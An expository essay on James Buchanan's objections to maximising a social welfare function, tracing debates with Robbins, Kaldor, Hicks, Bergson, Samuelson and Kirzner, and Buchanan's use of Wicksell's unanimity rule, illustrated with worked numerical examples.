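# James Buchanan's critique of maximising a social welfare function

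## Social welfare functions and the economics Buchanan opposed

James M. Buchanan (1919–2013) was an American economist who objected to the way many of his colleagues judged public policy. They worked out how well off each person would be under each available policy, combined those figures into one figure for society, and recommended the policy with the highest result. Economists call a rule that ranks states of society in this way a social welfare function. Buchanan denied that policy should maximise any such figure. He thought economists should study how separate people come to arrangements that benefit all of them, and that the test of whether a policy is an improvement is whether those people agree to it.

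Buchanan grew up on a farm in Tennessee, took his doctorate at the University of Chicago in 1948 and spent most of his career at universities in Virginia. He wrote his best-known book, *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), with Gordon Tullock. It helped found public choice, the field that studies voters, politicians and officials with the tools economists use on buyers and sellers. He won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 1986.

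Buchanan's objection could be any of three claims. The first is that a total for society is incoherent, so there is nothing to maximise. The second is that the total makes sense but it is wrong to pursue it at the expense of particular people. The third is that the idea is sound but governments lack the knowledge or the motives to apply it. A defender of social welfare functions can accept the third claim much more easily than the first, so it matters which of them his arguments support.

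### Robbins's definition of economics

In "What Should Economists Do?" (1964), which began as his presidential address to the Southern Economic Association, Buchanan extended the dispute to the definition of economics itself. Essential Scholars' *What Should Economists Do—and Not Do?* (2023) opens with the paper's central demand, that the "theory of markets", and not the "theory of resource allocation", belongs at centre stage. Buchanan named Lionel Robbins of the London School of Economics as his adversary. Robbins's definition of the subject, in a line that appears in Econlib's *A Liberty Classics Book Review of What Should Economists Do?*, "has served to retard rather than advance scientific progress".

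Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, defined economics as the science of human behaviour seen as "a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". Earlier English economists had mostly tied the subject to material welfare. Robbins thought this plainly wrong, since the theory of wages explains an orchestra's pay as well as a sewage collector's. On his definition, behaviour has an economic side when a person has to choose, because he wants more than one thing, lacks the time or means to get them all, and can put what he has to different uses. Someone who wants both bread and sleep, and has too few hours to get all he wants of each, has to give up some of one. In the second edition (1935) Robbins added that the ends must differ in importance, since otherwise the chooser would be stuck like the ass between two equally attractive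 bundles of hay. Howson, in *The Origins of Lionel Robbins's Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, describes Robbins's definition as still the most widely used.

Under Robbins's definition, even Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, has an economic problem. So does the executive of a communist society deciding how to divide labour between food and entertainment. Robbins accepted this, writing that exchange produces nearly all the interesting complications but is "a technical incident", subsidiary to the main fact of scarcity. Buchanan wanted economists to treat exchange as the main subject and scarcity as subsidiary.

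If economics is about allocating scarce means among ends, as Robbins defined it, then an economist advising a government with scarce means seems to need a ranking of society's ends. A social welfare function supplies one. Robbins himself did not draw this conclusion. He held that economics is neutral between ends, and he was one of the sharpest critics of adding up different people's satisfactions. Buchanan partly agreed with him in that criticism, though he opposed his definition of economics.

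### Three people, a road and a transfer

To see what such a function does, suppose Ann has an income of 1,000, Ben has 400 and Cal has 100. The government is considering a road that would raise Ann's income by 60 and Ben's by 30 but lower Cal's by 40, perhaps by taking traffic away from Cal's shop. It is also considering a transfer that would take 100 from Ann and give Cal 60, with the other 40 lost in running the scheme.

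| | Ann | Ben | Cal | Change in the sum of incomes | Change in the sum of log incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1,000 | 400 | 100 | – | – |
| With the road | 1,060 | 430 | 60 | +50 | about −0.38 |
| With the transfer | 900 | 400 | 160 | −40 | about +0.36 |

If the government maximises the sum of money, it builds the road and drops the transfer, because the road adds 90 and takes away 40, while the transfer adds 60 and takes away 100. A unit of money counts the same in this sum whoever gets it.

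But hardly anyone believes that losing 40 matters as little to someone with 100 as to someone with 1,000. Economists express this idea as diminishing marginal utility, which means that the more income a person has, the less one more unit adds to that person's utility (a number for how well off the person is). The natural logarithm behaves this way. At an income of *y*, a small extra unit raises log *y* by about 1/*y*, so it adds about 1/1,000 to Ann's utility, 1/400 to Ben's and 1/100 to Cal's, which is ten times as much for Cal as for Ann. Equal percentage changes in income therefore count equally, and any doubling adds about 0.69, whether from 100 to 200 or from 1,000 to 2,000.

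Now the verdicts turn round. The road gives Ann 6 per cent more, which adds 0.0583, and Ben 7.5 per cent more, which adds 0.0723, but it takes 40 per cent of Cal's income, which subtracts 0.5108. The sum falls by 0.38. The transfer subtracts 0.1054 for Ann and adds 0.4700 for Cal, a rise of 0.36. (A reader who distrusts logarithms can multiply the three incomes together instead, which gives the same ranking: 40 million now, about 27 million with the road, 57.6 million with the transfer.)

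The logarithm is convenient, but nobody has shown that it correctly describes how utility rises with income. Many other curves also flatten as income rises, and with a gentler one the sum could favour the road again. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, a utilitarian sum of this kind has no aversion to unequal utilities. It favours equal incomes only because extra money is assumed to benefit people less as their incomes rise.

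### What the sum of logs assumes

An economist needs more than a record of what Ann, Ben and Cal each prefer to add up their utilities. Utility is ordinal when only the order of the numbers means anything. If Cal prefers tea to coffee, then 2 and 1 represent the preference, and so do 100 and 1. Utility is cardinal when the gaps between the numbers also mean something, so that an economist can say Cal gains more by moving from coffee to tea than from water to coffee. Adding utilities requires cardinal numbers for each person and also interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's gain in welfare is larger or smaller than another person's loss. Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* recounts that the nineteenth-century utilitarians thought utility could in principle be cardinal and comparable between people, much as weight is. Most twentieth-century economists gave up the idea, mainly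 because nobody had found an accepted way to measure utility.

In the example, income and the logarithm of income put Ann's possible incomes in the same order, since more is better on both scales. The same is true for Ben and Cal. The two scales are therefore equally good as ordinal utilities, but adding them up leads to opposite conclusions about both the road and the transfer, and ordinal information alone gives no basis for choosing between the sums.

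"Utility" is also ambiguous. Pigou complained in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951) that economists had used the word for both the satisfaction people get and the strength of their desires, although people often want things that then disappoint them. A ranking based on satisfaction may therefore differ from one based on desire.

Robbins made the classic case against comparing different people's satisfactions. He was answering the argument that a rich man values an extra pound less than a poor man does, so moving a pound from the rich man to the poor man raises total satisfaction. Robbins replied that diminishing marginal utility describes how one person ranks the uses of his own goods, and does not justify comparing his satisfaction with someone else's. Observers who disagree about whether A prefers one thing to another can ask A or watch A choose, but Robbins argued that no test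 could settle whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000. He imagined a visitor from another civilisation who insists that members of his own caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of an inferior caste, and argued that we could not prove the visitor wrong, however angry he made us.

If we multiply Ann's log utility by that factor of ten and leave the others alone, the road raises the sum by 0.14 and the transfer lowers it by 0.58, so both verdicts switch back. Ann would still make the same choices for herself, because multiplying all her utilities by ten doesn't change how they compare with each other.

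Robbins's conclusion was narrower than people often think. He called comparisons of different people's satisfaction "essentially normative" and said they had no place in pure science, but he did not say that they were meaningless or that governments should stop making them. He observed that in public finance we agree to assume that people have equal capacities for satisfaction, and that this assumption may well be convenient. Showing that such comparisons are illegitimate because they are value judgements would take a further argument, which Robbins did not supply.

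### Tests that avoid comparison

Many economists still wanted to say that one policy was better than another. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, likened the difficulty to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. The investigator can substitute his own thermometer, which Hicks thought proper for a prophet but not for an economist. He can average the readings, but then he has to choose weights, and equal weights are only one option. Hicks preferred to look for changes that could be judged good without averaging.

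The clearest case is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Neither of the government's two plans qualifies, since the road harms Cal and the transfer harms Ann. Nearly every real policy harms someone, so an economist who relied on this principle alone could seldom judge a policy.

Nicholas Kaldor and Hicks therefore proposed a looser test in 1939. A change passes the Kaldor–Hicks test if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they do. Kaldor's example was the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which had benefited British landowners by keeping bread expensive. The road passes because Ann and Ben gain 90 between them, so they could give Cal 40 and still be ahead. The transfer fails because Cal's gain of 60 is too small to compensate Ann for her loss of 100. In these simple cases, the test gives the same answers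 as adding up gains and losses in money. But it can give contradictory rankings when a policy changes relative prices or the mix of goods. Feldman recounts Tibor Scitovsky's 1941 discovery that the test can rank one state above another and also the other above the first.

The test requires only that the winners could compensate the losers. Kaldor thought that whether to actually pay the landlords was a political question on which an economist had no special standing. Hicks agreed that no general principle settled when compensation was due, though he admitted that uncompensated reforms had left economic progress with "a roll of victims". It is not much help to Cal that Ann and Ben could have paid. If they do pay, everyone gains and the stricter Pareto standard is enough. Buchanan's remedy was to require that the payment be made and that Cal agree to it. The looser test remains in use. According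 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, practitioners of cost-benefit analysis still commonly add up what people are willing to pay, a method that tends to favour the rich because they can pay more.

### The Bergson–Samuelson function

Abram Bergson in 1938 and Paul Samuelson in 1947 instead wanted a complete ranking of the options, and they openly based it on ethical judgements. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Arrow illustrates why one might want such a ranking. Abolishing a tax on a single commodity, with suitable payments, could leave everybody better off. But many sets of payments would do that, some better for Ann and others for Cal, and the Pareto principle is no basis for choosing among them. Arrow also saw no reason for society to limit itself to changes that harm no one, unless it thinks the existing state of affairs has some moral claim.

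The Bergson–Samuelson social welfare function has the form

W(U₁(x), …, Uₙ(x)),

where x is a full description of a state of society, U₁(x) is the first person's utility in that state, and so on through all n people. W turns the list of utilities into one number, and the higher number marks the better state. Three versions come up again and again:

- The sum, W = U₁ + … + Uₙ. This is the utilitarian criterion.
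- A weighted sum, W = a₁U₁ + … + aₙUₙ, in which the weights a₁ to aₙ let some people's utility count for more.
- The welfare of the worst-off person, W = min(U₁, …, Uₙ), which economists call maximin.

If utility is measured by income, the plain sum of utilities is the sum of money, and the verdicts are those already given. If Cal's income counts double, both plans are improvements, the road by 10 and the transfer by 20. The road remains an improvement as long as Cal's weight is below 2.25. Under maximin, only Cal's income matters. The road is bad because it reduces the lowest income from 100 to 60, and the transfer is good because it raises that income to 160. Maximin is the most extreme of the three, since no gain to Ann, however large, could make up for Cal losing a single unit.

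The formula does not determine which version is right. Samuelson wrote that "any possible opinion is admissible". Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005) defend the function against its best-known critics in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, but they concede that this openness left it useless for making policy decisions. Bergson and Samuelson did require that W respect the Pareto principle. They also hoped to build the utilities from people's ordinal rankings alone and to compare them using ethical principles. So even a successful attack on the utilitarian sum would leave most of their framework intact. To defeat the framework, Buchanan needed an objection to ranking societies by any W at all.

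Kenneth Arrow then used the name "social welfare function" for something different, a rule that derives a social ranking of the possible states from every individual's ranking of them. Majority voting is an attempt at such a rule. Bergson's function starts from the preferences people actually have, whereas Arrow's must work for any preferences they might have had and treat the different cases consistently. Samuelson quantified the difference using three people and three options. Each person can rank the options in 13 ways, counting ties, so there are 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 possible combinations of rankings. Bergson needs a social ranking for one of them, while Arrow needs a rule that covers them all. Samuelson suggested calling Arrow's rule a "Constitutional Function", but the name did not catch on. When Arrow proved that no such rule can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions,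 many economists concluded that his proof also defeated Bergson's function. Fleurbaey and Mongin reject that conclusion.

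## Buchanan's argument that economics studies cooperation

Buchanan formed his view of social welfare early. His article "The Pure Theory of Government Finance" came out in the *Journal of Political Economy* in December 1949, a year after his doctorate. It was about public finance, the branch of economics that studies taxes and government spending. According to the Fraser Institute's *The “Organismic” versus the Individualistic Conception of Collective Choice*, English-language economists in the field at the time asked how taxes affected the economy and the distribution of income, and what made a tax appropriate. They described spending but rarely tried to explain it, and they assumed that governments pursued the public interest.

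### Two pictures of the state

Buchanan contrasted two views of a government's budget. On the view he called organismic, the state is a single being that acts for society as a whole, weighing gains against losses much as a person does. On the individualistic view, the state is a set of arrangements through which people act together to get some of the things they want. Such a state makes no decisions apart from the people in it. It has "no ends other than those of its individual members", as Buchanan put it in a line that appears at the head of the Fraser Institute's *The Individualistic Approach to Fiscal Policy* (2023).

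If the state is a single being, its finance minister should tax and spend until the last pound spent adds as much to society's utility as collecting it takes away. Buchanan objected that "social utility" was too vague to be of much use, and that the theory of maximising it gave "little or no direct guidance" to the people who set budgets. As with the transfer from Ann to Cal, how much the minister should tax and spend would depend on whether utility meant income or its logarithm.

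This shows that the rule is empty until somebody says how to measure social utility, which a defender can do. Buchanan's objection that the state has no ends of its own is also weaker than it looks. The Bergson–Samuelson function W(U₁, …, Uₙ) contains only the utilities of individual members, so an economist who maximises it can agree with him. The problem is who makes the decision, because somebody has to turn those n utilities into one ranking and act on it. Buchanan insisted that economists study how people come to form a group and the procedures by which the group decides.

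### From one person's budget to society's

Buchanan put the point to the whole profession in his address "What Should Economists Do?", which the *Southern Economic Journal* printed in January 1964. Shughart and Thomas's *What Did Economists Do?* (2014) and Alain Marciano's review for Econlib both date the address to November 1963, and Cachanosky and Lopez's *Rediscovering Buchanan's rediscovery* (2020) also gives 1963. The British economist Robert Sugden dates it to 1962 in *What should economists do now?*, but this looks like a slip.

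Buchanan began by pointing out that Robbins had defined economics in terms of scarce means and competing ends without saying whose ends he meant. A person has to allocate scarce means, and so does a family that lives on one budget. It is then easy, Buchanan wrote, "to slip across the bridge" from individuals to "social" aggregates and ask how society should allocate its resources. In a textbook passage quoted in Essential Scholars, Samuelson made this move by defining economics as the study of "how men and society end up choosing" to use what they have.

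In a later essay, which Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017) excerpts, Buchanan described what an economist needs after crossing. Someone torn between bread and sleep can weigh one against the other. But if different people want a country's steel for hospitals, cars and bridges, the economist needs "some common denominator" that turns all their demands into amounts of one thing, which economists call "utility" or "value". The best allocation is then simply the one in which the last tonne of steel in each use yields the same value. Buchanan learned this economics as a student but came to think that it "generates intellectual confusion".

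Buchanan thought it was a mistake to treat a country like a household. A household has an income, and somebody decides how to spend it, perhaps two parents together. A country has an income only in the sense that a statistician can add up what millions of people earn, and those people spend their earnings separately, on their own plans.

Marciano, in the Econlib review, calls this a slippery-slope argument, and it has the usual weakness of one. Robbins accepted the starting point but did not go on to treat society like a single person, since he refused to add up different people's satisfactions. If economists often move from individuals to society, they should be careful, but it doesn't follow that their conclusions are wrong. To show that, Buchanan needed the separate claim that only individuals choose, even when they act in groups. He had already used this claim in 1954 against Arrow's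 requirement that society's choices be consistent.

### Why a known objective leaves only computation

Buchanan's next point applies to individuals as well as societies. Suppose Cal has 100 to spend on bread and cheese, which each cost 2 a unit, and his utility is the logarithm of the amount of bread plus the logarithm of the amount of cheese. He does best by buying 25 units of each. Anyone who knows his utility function, his budget and the prices can work this out without him. Buchanan told his audience that if he knew what he wanted, "a computer can make all of my choices for me". If he did not know, a computer could not help, because there would be no utility function for it to work from.

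Buchanan concluded that a person with a fully specified objective makes no real choice. Essential Scholars gives the example of someone offered the same glass of beer for five dollars or for six, which people would say is not much of a choice.

The same holds for a government that has adopted a social welfare function. Given W, everyone's income and a list of policies, the government can find the best policy by arithmetic. Buchanan called such work "applied mathematics" or "managerial science" and said that economists who did it had turned into social engineers.

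Buchanan's argument works better as a point about who makes the decision. Once somebody has written down W, everything else follows, so that person has in effect chosen the policy, and they could not have derived W from economics. Bergson and Samuelson, who openly based W on ethical judgements, would not have disputed this. The argument is weak as a complaint about computation, which is useful elsewhere, as when engineers compute the loads on bridges.

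### Crusoe and Friday

Buchanan then gave his audience the example of Robinson Crusoe, in whose situation Robbins had also found an economic problem. Buchanan thought that Crusoe, while alone, faced a problem of computation in which economists had no special part to play.

When Friday arrives, Crusoe can treat him as part of nature, "simply as a means to his own ends". Friday may resist, which makes Crusoe's calculations harder, but Crusoe is still calculating how to get what he wants from his surroundings. If the two clash, "a 'fight' ensues, and to the victor go the spoils". Crusoe can also deal with Friday as someone whose agreement he needs. The two then trade, which Buchanan described as "wholly different, and wholly new".

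Suppose Crusoe has fish and would give up to three for a coconut, while Friday has coconuts and would trade one for anything more than one fish. If they trade two fish for a coconut, each is better off by his own judgment. Nobody has to find out whether Crusoe gains more than Friday, and the two share no objective. Any price between one and three fish would suit both, so they have to settle it themselves, and even an onlooker who knew their preferences couldn't calculate it.

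At a price of 1.1 fish, Crusoe gets nearly all the benefit, and at 2.9 fish, Friday does. A social welfare function could rank these two outcomes, but Buchanan considers only whether the two men agreed. A utilitarian will see this as a gap in his argument.

In *The Calculus of Consent*, he and Tullock had argued that people trade "because they are different". If people all had the same interests and endowments, there would be no organised economic activity to explain and "[e]ach man would be a Crusoe". So the variety of people's wants makes it hard to find one objective for society, but it also lets them gain from trading with one another.

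Buchanan wanted to call a subject of this kind "catallactics", meaning economics understood as the study of exchange. The word "economics" comes from the Greek for household management, and a household can have one budget and one plan. "Catallactics" supposedly goes back to lectures that Richard Whately published in 1832, soon after he held the Drummond Chair at Oxford, according to *On Exchange and Its Gains*. The Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek also adopted the word, and liked that its Greek root verb could mean turning an enemy into a friend.

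Buchanan's other suggestion was "symbiotics", after the biologists' term for different organisms that live together to their mutual benefit. He chose it partly to exclude pure conflict, such as a fight over spoils, which may call for clever strategy but in his view was not part of economics. That boundary is hard to maintain, because Crusoe and Friday cooperate when they trade but also conflict over the price.

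### Draining the swamp

Buchanan thought that cooperation extended beyond buying and selling. His example was a community beside a swamp full of mosquitoes. Suppose ten households live there, draining the swamp would cost 1,000, and each household would gain 200. No household will pay 1,000 for a benefit of 200. Each would also like the others to pay, because the mosquitoes would disappear for everyone. Economists usually call this a market failure and recommend that the government drain the swamp and tax the residents.

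Essential Scholars points out that no exchange takes place in this solution. The government somehow determines that the benefits to society exceed the cost, and goes ahead. Buchanan expected the residents to look for "more inclusive trading" arrangements of their own. All ten could sign a contract to pay 100 each, provided the others did too, which would leave each of them 100 better off. Or a developer could buy all the houses, drain the swamp and sell at a profit. Buchanan accepted that if every private scheme failed, people might hand the job to a government, "again voluntarily, at least at some ultimate constitutional level". He meant that they would agree to the rules under which it taxed them, even if they did not agree to each tax.

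With these figures, an economist who adds up the money and an economist who follows Buchanan would both drain the swamp. Their recommendations would differ if an eleventh resident shot ducks there and stood to lose 300. Draining would still yield a net gain of 700, which is enough for the first economist to recommend it. Buchanan's follower would want the ten households to pay the duck shooter enough to win his agreement, which they could afford to do.

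They might not manage it, however. Marciano's Econlib review describes the address as optimistic, since Buchanan assumed that people would find a solution if one existed, and adds that his optimism later faded. Ten neighbours might well draw up such a contract, but ten thousand could easily fail to, for the same reason that nobody drained the swamp alone.

### A market is not a means to anything

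Buchanan saw the market as a great many people trading with one another for their own purposes. He said it is "not a means toward the accomplishment of anything", and so he rejected even the praise economists often give it as an efficient way of using society's resources.

Buchanan blamed the opposite view partly on the model of perfect competition, in which buyers and sellers take prices as given and solve their own maximisation problems without dealing with each other. He said the model was flawed because it moved choice "from a social-institutional context to a physical-computational one". Someone who thinks of the market as a device for solving equations will naturally ask whether it solves them well, and whether a planner could do better. As Sugden explains, Buchanan thought the process mattered more than the solution. People bargain, make side payments and sign contracts, and each deal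 changes what others can usefully do. A competitive equilibrium is the point at which nobody can find another deal worth making.

In a passage that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2015) reproduces, Buchanan accepted that trade can be efficient "in the personal sense of moving from less-preferred to more-preferred positions" on terms acceptable to both sides. Crusoe's trade with Friday is efficient in that sense. But Buchanan held that the word "efficiency" has no clear meaning when economists apply it to the combined result of everybody's trades.

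Buchanan never gave up this argument. In 1985 he wrote that economists should never have judged markets primarily by their ability "to maximize pleasure over pain" (quoted in DBx, 2017, *Quotation of the Day*). In a 1991 article, he and Viktor Vanberg wrote that the market economy as a whole "neither maximizes nor minimizes anything" (quoted in Cafe Hayek, 2022, *Quotation of the Day*). In a statement printed by the Dallas Fed (2003), he gave three reasons why he had always been an outsider in his profession, one of which was that he had refused to treat allocative efficiency "as an independent standard of evaluation".

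This seems right as a description of markets, but it undermines social welfare functions less than Buchanan supposed. A flood has no purpose, and people still judge it bad. An economist can accept that the market has no purpose and still think it better that Cal ends up with 160 than with 60. A social welfare function ranks outcomes whether or not anyone aimed at them. Buchanan himself sometimes considered results. Sugden quotes him in 1986 describing economics as the study of how free people can live together without overt conflict while "using resources with tolerable efficiency". He could reply that he meant only that people leave few worthwhile trades unmade.

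### Kirzner's objection

Marciano's Econlib review describes a letter Buchanan received in March 1964 from Israel Kirzner, a former doctoral student of the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises. Kirzner thought the paper "excellent" but could not understand why it left out Mises and Hayek, who in his opinion were already doing what Buchanan recommended. He also thought Buchanan was wrong to set exchange against choice. For Mises, the theory of exchange was the best-developed part of a general science of human action. People's plans lead them to trade, and markets are the result. In the reply he published in 1965, Kirzner wrote that Buchanan's propensity to trade fits "without strain" into Robbins's economics, because people look for trades to avoid wasting what they have.

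The island example supports Kirzner. Crusoe trades two fish for a coconut because he prefers the coconut, and if he were indifferent, there would be no trade to study.

Buchanan answered on 25 March. He explained that he had discussed Hayek, Mises and Kirzner in his first draft but had cut the page to save space, and he copied it into the letter. In it he granted that their work was "a significant improvement" on Robbins, but objected that a definition based on choice has no boundary. People choose their spouses, their religion and when to get up in the morning, and under such a definition economists could claim to study all of it. Within a few decades, many of them did. Buchanan wanted to confine himself to "individual choice behavior that involves conscious cooperation among individuals" and to the institutions that grow out of it.

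Buchanan had retreated from his position in the address. He now treated cooperation as one kind of choice, and the only remaining disagreement was over how many kinds economists should study.

Marciano (2024), in *What should economists do?*, argues that Buchanan's real opponent was Mises, and that Buchanan wanted economists to study exchange only when it comes from a desire to exchange. On this reading, a customer who deals with a baker merely to get bread is using the baker as a resource, much as Crusoe first used Friday. This suits what Buchanan said about treating people as means, but it would exclude most shopping from economics, which is odd for someone who wanted the theory of markets at the centre of the subject. Sugden's milder reading, that Buchanan saw exchange as a way for people to cooperate even though their interests differ, fits the address better.

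Kirzner's objection does not help defenders of social welfare functions. He argued that economists must start from individual choices, which does not imply that societies choose. Buchanan could have fully conceded the point about Crusoe's reasons for trading and still refused to extend the idea of choice from individuals to society.

Buchanan softened his position in *Economics and its scientific neighbors* (1966), where, on Marciano's account, he was already treating economics as both a logic of choice and a science of exchange. The reconciliation was only partial, as in 1979 he was still calling the maximising approach the "fatal methodological flaw" of modern economics. Kirzner's position also changed, and by 1979, according to *Lionel Robbins* (2009), he was complaining that economising, for Robbins, "simply means shuffling around available resources".

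### What Buchanan did not reject

On Sugden's reading, Buchanan did not reject models in which people maximise. Buchanan said that Frank Knight's lectures on price theory at Chicago had converted him to the market. He described his own work at the University of Virginia from 1957 to 1968 as promoting an understanding of the price system, which economists explain largely by assuming that people do the best they can at the prices they face. He did not object to perfect competition for being unrealistic, since he thought any model that makes predictions is unrealistic. In 1982 he cited experiments in which rats behaved roughly in line with the theory of utility maximisation, and he accepted that there was room for a predictive science of that kind alongside the study of exchange.

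Economists can model individuals as maximisers without assuming that society maximises anything. Game theorists illustrate this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two prisoners each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. Their individual maximising doesn't produce a maximum for the pair. Buchanan's address attacked maximising in general, and he later denied that a person's utility exists apart from their choices. Readers who find that hard to believe can accept that Ann, Ben and Cal each have a utility function and still agree with Buchanan that there isn't one for the three of them together.

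### The argument in numbered steps

Buchanan never set out his case as a formal argument. The rough reconstruction below draws on his papers of 1949 and 1964, and includes a moral premise that he stated most clearly in 1991.

1. Only individual people want things, make choices, and gain or lose. A society has no wants or choices over and above theirs. (Factual)
2. To maximise is to pick whatever comes highest on a scale that somebody has already specified. With the scale in hand, the rest is computation. (Conceptual)
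3. People want different things, and they do not all share one ranking of the possible states of society. (Factual)
4. So a society has no social welfare function of its own. If one guides policy, some person or group has picked it. (From 1, 2 and 3)
5. People who want different things can still all gain, each in his own judgement, through trade and through wider agreements like the one to drain the swamp. (Factual)
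6. No person or group is entitled to impose its own ranking on others who have not agreed to it. (Moral)
7. So governments should not choose policies by maximising a social welfare function. They should look for arrangements that the people affected can agree to, and economists should study how people arrive at them. (Conclusion)

The first premise is close to common sense. Parliaments and companies make decisions in the ordinary sense of the word, but Buchanan claims that such a decision consists of what the members do under their rules, with no further mind behind it.

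The premise that society is not an organism does not by itself make a total for society meaningless. The people in a lift have a total weight, although no extra person in the lift weighs that much, and that total can be enough to snap the cable. The total makes sense because a kilogram is the same for everybody. If there were a common unit of utility, total utility would make sense too, even though society has no mind. Buchanan therefore also needs an argument against interpersonal comparisons of utility to show that the utilitarian criterion is incoherent.

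Bergson and Samuelson could have accepted the first five steps. An economist who builds ethical views into W can state them and give reasons for them. The argument counts against that economist only if we add the sixth premise, which is the only moral one.

Buchanan left this premise mostly unstated in 1964. In a 1991 passage that Sugden quotes, he wrote that "individuals are the ultimate sovereigns in matters of social organization". He concluded that economists should address their proposals to citizens and stop writing as if for a benevolent despot. The Fraser Institute traces this conviction to his belief in moral equality. He thought that being cleverer, richer or better educated than others didn't entitle anyone to a larger say.

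Utilitarians also believe in moral equality, and express it by giving everyone's utility the same weight in the total. In the swamp example, a utilitarian would count the duck shooter's loss in full, find that it is smaller than his neighbours' gains, and drain the swamp. Buchanan would instead give the duck shooter an equal say, so he could refuse until his neighbours paid him.

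## Consent as the test of a good policy

If every resident has the duck shooter's right to refuse, governments need a way to draft proposals that nobody will want to refuse. Buchanan found one in the work of Knut Wicksell (1851–1926), a Swedish economist who published a theory of just taxation in German in 1896. According to Filoso's *The Impossible Unanimity* (2026), Buchanan remembered discovering the book as an intellectual epiphany, and he translated part of it into English.

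### Wicksell's joint vote on spending and taxes

Wicksell wanted people to pay no more in taxes for a public service than they think it is worth, just as they need not overpay when they shop. Thomas (2023), in *Knut Wicksell*, explains that Wicksell objected to deciding on public spending and taxes separately, because legislators then never compare what a service is worth to people with what it costs them. He proposed that parliament vote on each new item of spending together with the taxes to pay for it, and pass the package only if everyone, or nearly everyone, approved.

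Suppose a bridge costs 90 and is worth 60 to the northern district of a country, 40 to the middle district and 20 to the southern one. If each district pays 30, the south loses 10 and votes no. But the bridge is worth 120 in all, so some division of the cost must leave every district better off. With taxes of 45, 30 and 15, for example, the districts would gain 15, 10 and 5.

Now suppose the bridge is worth 40 to the north, 40 to the middle and nothing to the south. The benefits total 80 and the taxes must total 90, so at least one district will lose and refuse, however the taxes are divided. Under majority rule with equal taxes, however, the bridge gets built, because the north and the middle each gain 10 and outvote the south, which loses 30.

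Wicksell argued that whenever a service is worth more than it costs, there is in theory some way of dividing the cost that everyone would accept. If parliament could not find one, he took the failure as the only possible proof that the service was not worth its cost, and thought parliament should reject it "on rational grounds". The vote therefore tests whether the bridge is worth its cost, and no official has to estimate what it is worth to the north.

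Filoso points out that the joint vote was also Wicksell's answer to free riding. If the districts paid for the bridge by voluntary gifts, each would understate its benefit and hope to use a bridge the others had paid for. Under Wicksell's rule, a district that pretends not to want the bridge may lose it. A district might still pretend, to push more of the cost onto the others, and a single stubborn district can block the bridge. Wicksell saw this danger, so he was willing to accept large majorities, such as three quarters or seven eighths, instead of unanimity.

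He did not intend the rule to keep government small. Thomas quotes his prediction that the state would take on many activities then left to private groups, because people would stop opposing useful public services once they knew nobody could overcharge them. She adds that Buchanan did not share this expectation.

Wicksell also held that consent produces just taxes only if people start from a just distribution of wealth, since it would be "absurd to speak of a just part of an unjust whole". He therefore favoured heavy inheritance taxes, but the rich could veto them under his own rule, and Filoso concludes that he never resolved the conflict. *The Wicksellian Unanimity Rule* (2009) traces two rival schools of public finance to the same essay by Wicksell. Richard Musgrave, who led one of them, wanted governments to redistribute by compulsory taxation first and to rely on consent for the rest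 of the budget. Buchanan required consent throughout and dropped the condition that the starting distribution be just, which exposed him to the criticism that he favoured people who were already well off.

Even so, Buchanan told Musgrave that they were both Kantians, whereas the economists who calculate optimal taxes were "really Benthamites". Kant held that we must never treat people merely as means, and Jeremy Bentham founded modern utilitarianism. The remark suggests that Buchanan thought his disagreement with the maximisers was fundamentally moral.

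### A policy proposal as a hypothesis

In *Positive Economics, Welfare Economics, and Political Economy* (1959), Buchanan used Wicksell's rule to work out what economists could properly say about policy. Milton Friedman had recently urged economists to keep their science, which makes predictions that evidence can refute, separate from their recommendations. Buchanan thought an economist who accepted this, along with Robbins's doubts about comparing people's satisfactions, could still recommend policies, provided the recommendations took the form of predictions.

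In Buchanan's procedure, the economist looks for a change that might benefit everyone. He estimates what it would be worth to each person and works out payments from the gainers to the losers. He then proposes the change and the payments as a package, on the hypothesis that everyone affected prefers it to the status quo. Those affected vote, and the hypothesis survives only if they all agree. If anyone refuses, the economist tries different payments or a different plan.

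Buchanan compared this economist to a doctor who prescribes a treatment and changes it if the patient does not recover. He admitted that the comparison could mislead, because a doctor can take the patient's temperature, while in politics the only sign of recovery is that people agree. A rise in national income would not count as such a sign, because Buchanan considered a person better off only if he had moved to a new position when he was free to stay put.

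Kaldor left politicians to decide whether to pay compensation, but Buchanan needed the payment as evidence that a policy was an improvement. He defined full compensation as whatever sum wins the consent of all parties, so nobody can know the right amount until people have accepted it. He wrote that "only through the compensation device can appropriate criteria for 'improvement' be discovered" (quoted in Students for Liberty, 2024).

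### The bargain over the road

Suppose an economist proposes building the road and having Ann pay Cal 35 and Ben pay Cal 15.

| | Ann | Ben | Cal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the road | +60 | +30 | −40 | +50 |
| Payment | −35 | −15 | +50 | 0 |
| Net gain | +25 | +15 | +10 | +50 |

With the payments, the three incomes are 1,025, 415 and 110, so all three people vote yes if they care only about their own incomes. The road now raises the sum of the logarithms of their incomes by about 0.16, as well as the sum of the incomes. It also raises any other measure that increases with each person's income, including one that counts Ann's satisfaction ten times over, as Robbins's visitor might have wished. Because everyone gains, we can tell that the road is an improvement without comparing their gains.

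But the loss of 40 is only the economist's estimate. Cal may love his shop on its busy corner and refuse to accept less than 95 for losing the traffic. Ann and Ben together gain 90 and won't pay more than that, so the three can't reach an agreement. Buchanan's economist would then drop the proposal. An economist who applied the Kaldor–Hicks test using Cal's lost income would still recommend the road. That recommendation would be wrong even by the test's own standard, because the winners could not compensate Cal.

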